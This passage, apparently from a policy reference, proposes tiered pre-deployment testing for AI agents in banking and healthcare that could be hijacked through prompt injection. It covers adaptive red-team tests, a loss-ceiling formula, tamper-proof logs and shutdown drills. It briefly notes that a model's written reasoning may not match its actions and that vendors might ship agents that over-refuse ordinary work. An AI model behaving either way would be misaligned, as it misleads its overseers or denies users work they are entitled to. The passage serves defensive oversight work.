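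| EU AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate" result, with figures only for accuracy | Law, applies from December 2027 |
| AIUC-1 | Controls and quarterly tests, with no ceiling | In use, with certification |

### A possible requirement

The requirement below is this reference's own synthesis, and no regulator or standards body has proposed it. It would apply to agents with production access in finance, healthcare and defence. Like the OCC's framework, it starts from what a hijacked agent could do.

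| Tier | Worst likely result of a hijacking | Examples | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Staff can undo it cheaply | Drafting payments for an employee to check | The organisation's own tests |
| Medium | A limited loss that the organisation can make good | Paying accounts on file under a daily cap | An independent adaptive test, with harm below a stated ceiling |
| High | Serious injury, a large theft or a disclosure nobody can reverse | Paying new accounts, changing doses, dispatching fuel | The same test, plus a control that holds when attackers have full command of the agent |

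Phone makers already work with tiers like these, since Android tolerates more successful spoofs from a fingerprint sensor that can do less.

In the adaptive test, a team independent of both the developer and the project would attack the agent as the organisation has configured it, with its real tools, permissions and filters. The team would report the number of scenarios, the attempts allowed at each and the time skilled people spent. A minimum of 100 attempts per scenario seems sensible for the medium tier, because Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks much less well when attackers had 100 attempts than when they had one. For 90 scenarios that means up to 9,000 attempts, about as many as the 8,000 in one of Anthropic's coding tests. Automated attackers can make most of them, and employees need to see only the payments that a hijacked agent proposes. Banks that already do penetration tests under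 DORA could include the agent in those.

**The ceiling.** The limit would apply to harm from the whole system, not to the model's attack success rate. The organisation would state the largest yearly loss *H* it accepts, the number of attacks a year *a* it assumes, and the largest loss *L* from one hijacking. The number of clean trials it needs is then roughly

$$n \approx \frac{3 \times a \times L}{H}$$

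For a ceiling of €10,000 a year, the payment agent would need:

| Largest loss per hijacking | Attacks a year | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | 60 | 720 |
| €5,000 | 60 | 90 |
| €5,000 | 600 | 900 |

Lowering the cap on payments reduces the testing required by the same factor as the loss. This rewards banks for limiting what the agent can do, which they control, and relies less on the model's resistance to attack, which is mostly outside their control. Banks have little data on *a*, so regulators would have to supply a cautious default at first.

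The harm from a wrong insulin dose or an exposed informant should not be measured in money, so the main evidence in such cases would be a direct-control test, in which testers take over the agent's credentials and tools and try to cause the harm themselves. David C's advice to assume the worst an attacker could do with those tools leads to the same test. If the testers could get a lethal dose to a patient, the hospital needs another barrier, however rarely prompt injection succeeds against the model.

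A change to the model, tools or permissions would require a new test of whatever it affects. AIUC's list of material changes also includes some that are easy to overlook, such as a new data source, longer memory, a higher approval threshold or a change of hosting. A fallback model that sometimes answers in place of the main one should also count. If a supplier swaps the model without notice, the agent would go back to drafting until the new test is finished.

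Logs would have to cover what the agent read, which tools it called, whose permissions it used and who approved the result. The agent shouldn't be able to edit these records. AIUC advises against treating a model's written reasoning as proof of what it did, because the two may not match. Staff would rehearse a shutdown at least once a year and record how long it took to shut the agent down and account for all unfinished work.

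**Incident reports.** Organisations would report near misses and successful hijackings to their regulator, even when the loss was small. AIUC defines a near miss as an event that could have become an incident but didn't, for example because a control worked. Reports that name the control that stopped each attack would show which defences are worthwhile. They would also replace the guess for *a* with a count, though only of the attacks somebody noticed.

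### Objections

People will probably try to game these numbers. A vendor could choose easy scenarios, train the model on the test attacks, or ship an agent that refuses so much work that it is hard to misuse. The independent team should therefore choose the scenarios, keep its attacks private and publish the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. A ceiling on losses is also harder to game than a ceiling on hijackings, because it is clear whether money left the bank.

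Specific test requirements don't stop testers from going easy on customers to win the next contract. Regulators could assign the testers, or publish how many later hijackings each testing firm's tests had missed. AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance providers or methods can produce "correlated false confidence". But a vague duty to test "appropriately" is at least as easy to game.

Another complaint is that the results will be out of date before the paperwork is finished. ETSI (2026) makes much the same criticism of traditional AI audits, and has published a specification for automated, continuous assessment instead. Continuous checks are good at detecting changes such as a raised payment limit, but much worse at detecting that a criminal has invented a new attack.

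It is better to rely most on evidence that ages slowly. A test showing that the payment system refuses accounts that aren't on file stays valid as new models and attacks appear, until somebody changes the payment system. Adaptive test results go stale, so they should carry an expiry date, and AIUC-1's three months is a reasonable starting point. A failing result remains useful after it expires, because an agent that failed in March is unlikely to have become safe by June unless someone has changed it.

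Cost is the hardest objection to answer. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC-1 certification typically takes four to eight weeks, and a test with 90 scenarios and a skilled team would add to that. A large bank can spread the expense over millions of payments, but a small one may have a single agent handling 200 invoices a month. EU lawmakers accepted a version of this argument in the AI Act amendment, which extends some of the relief for small companies to mid-sized ones.

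Tiered requirements help small banks, because a bank can keep its agent in the low tier by letting it only draft. The bank gives up little by doing so, since an employee who spends two minutes on each of 200 invoices a month needs under seven hours. Small banks that buy the same product could also share the cost of testing it. Each bank would still have to test its own permissions, approval steps and supplier records, because a shared test can't show how one bank has set its limits.

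A small firm whose business depends on letting an agent release payments to new accounts would still be at some disadvantage. A lighter test for that firm would be hard to justify, because its customers can lose as much to a fraudster as anyone else's. Public money for shared testing would be a fairer way to help it.
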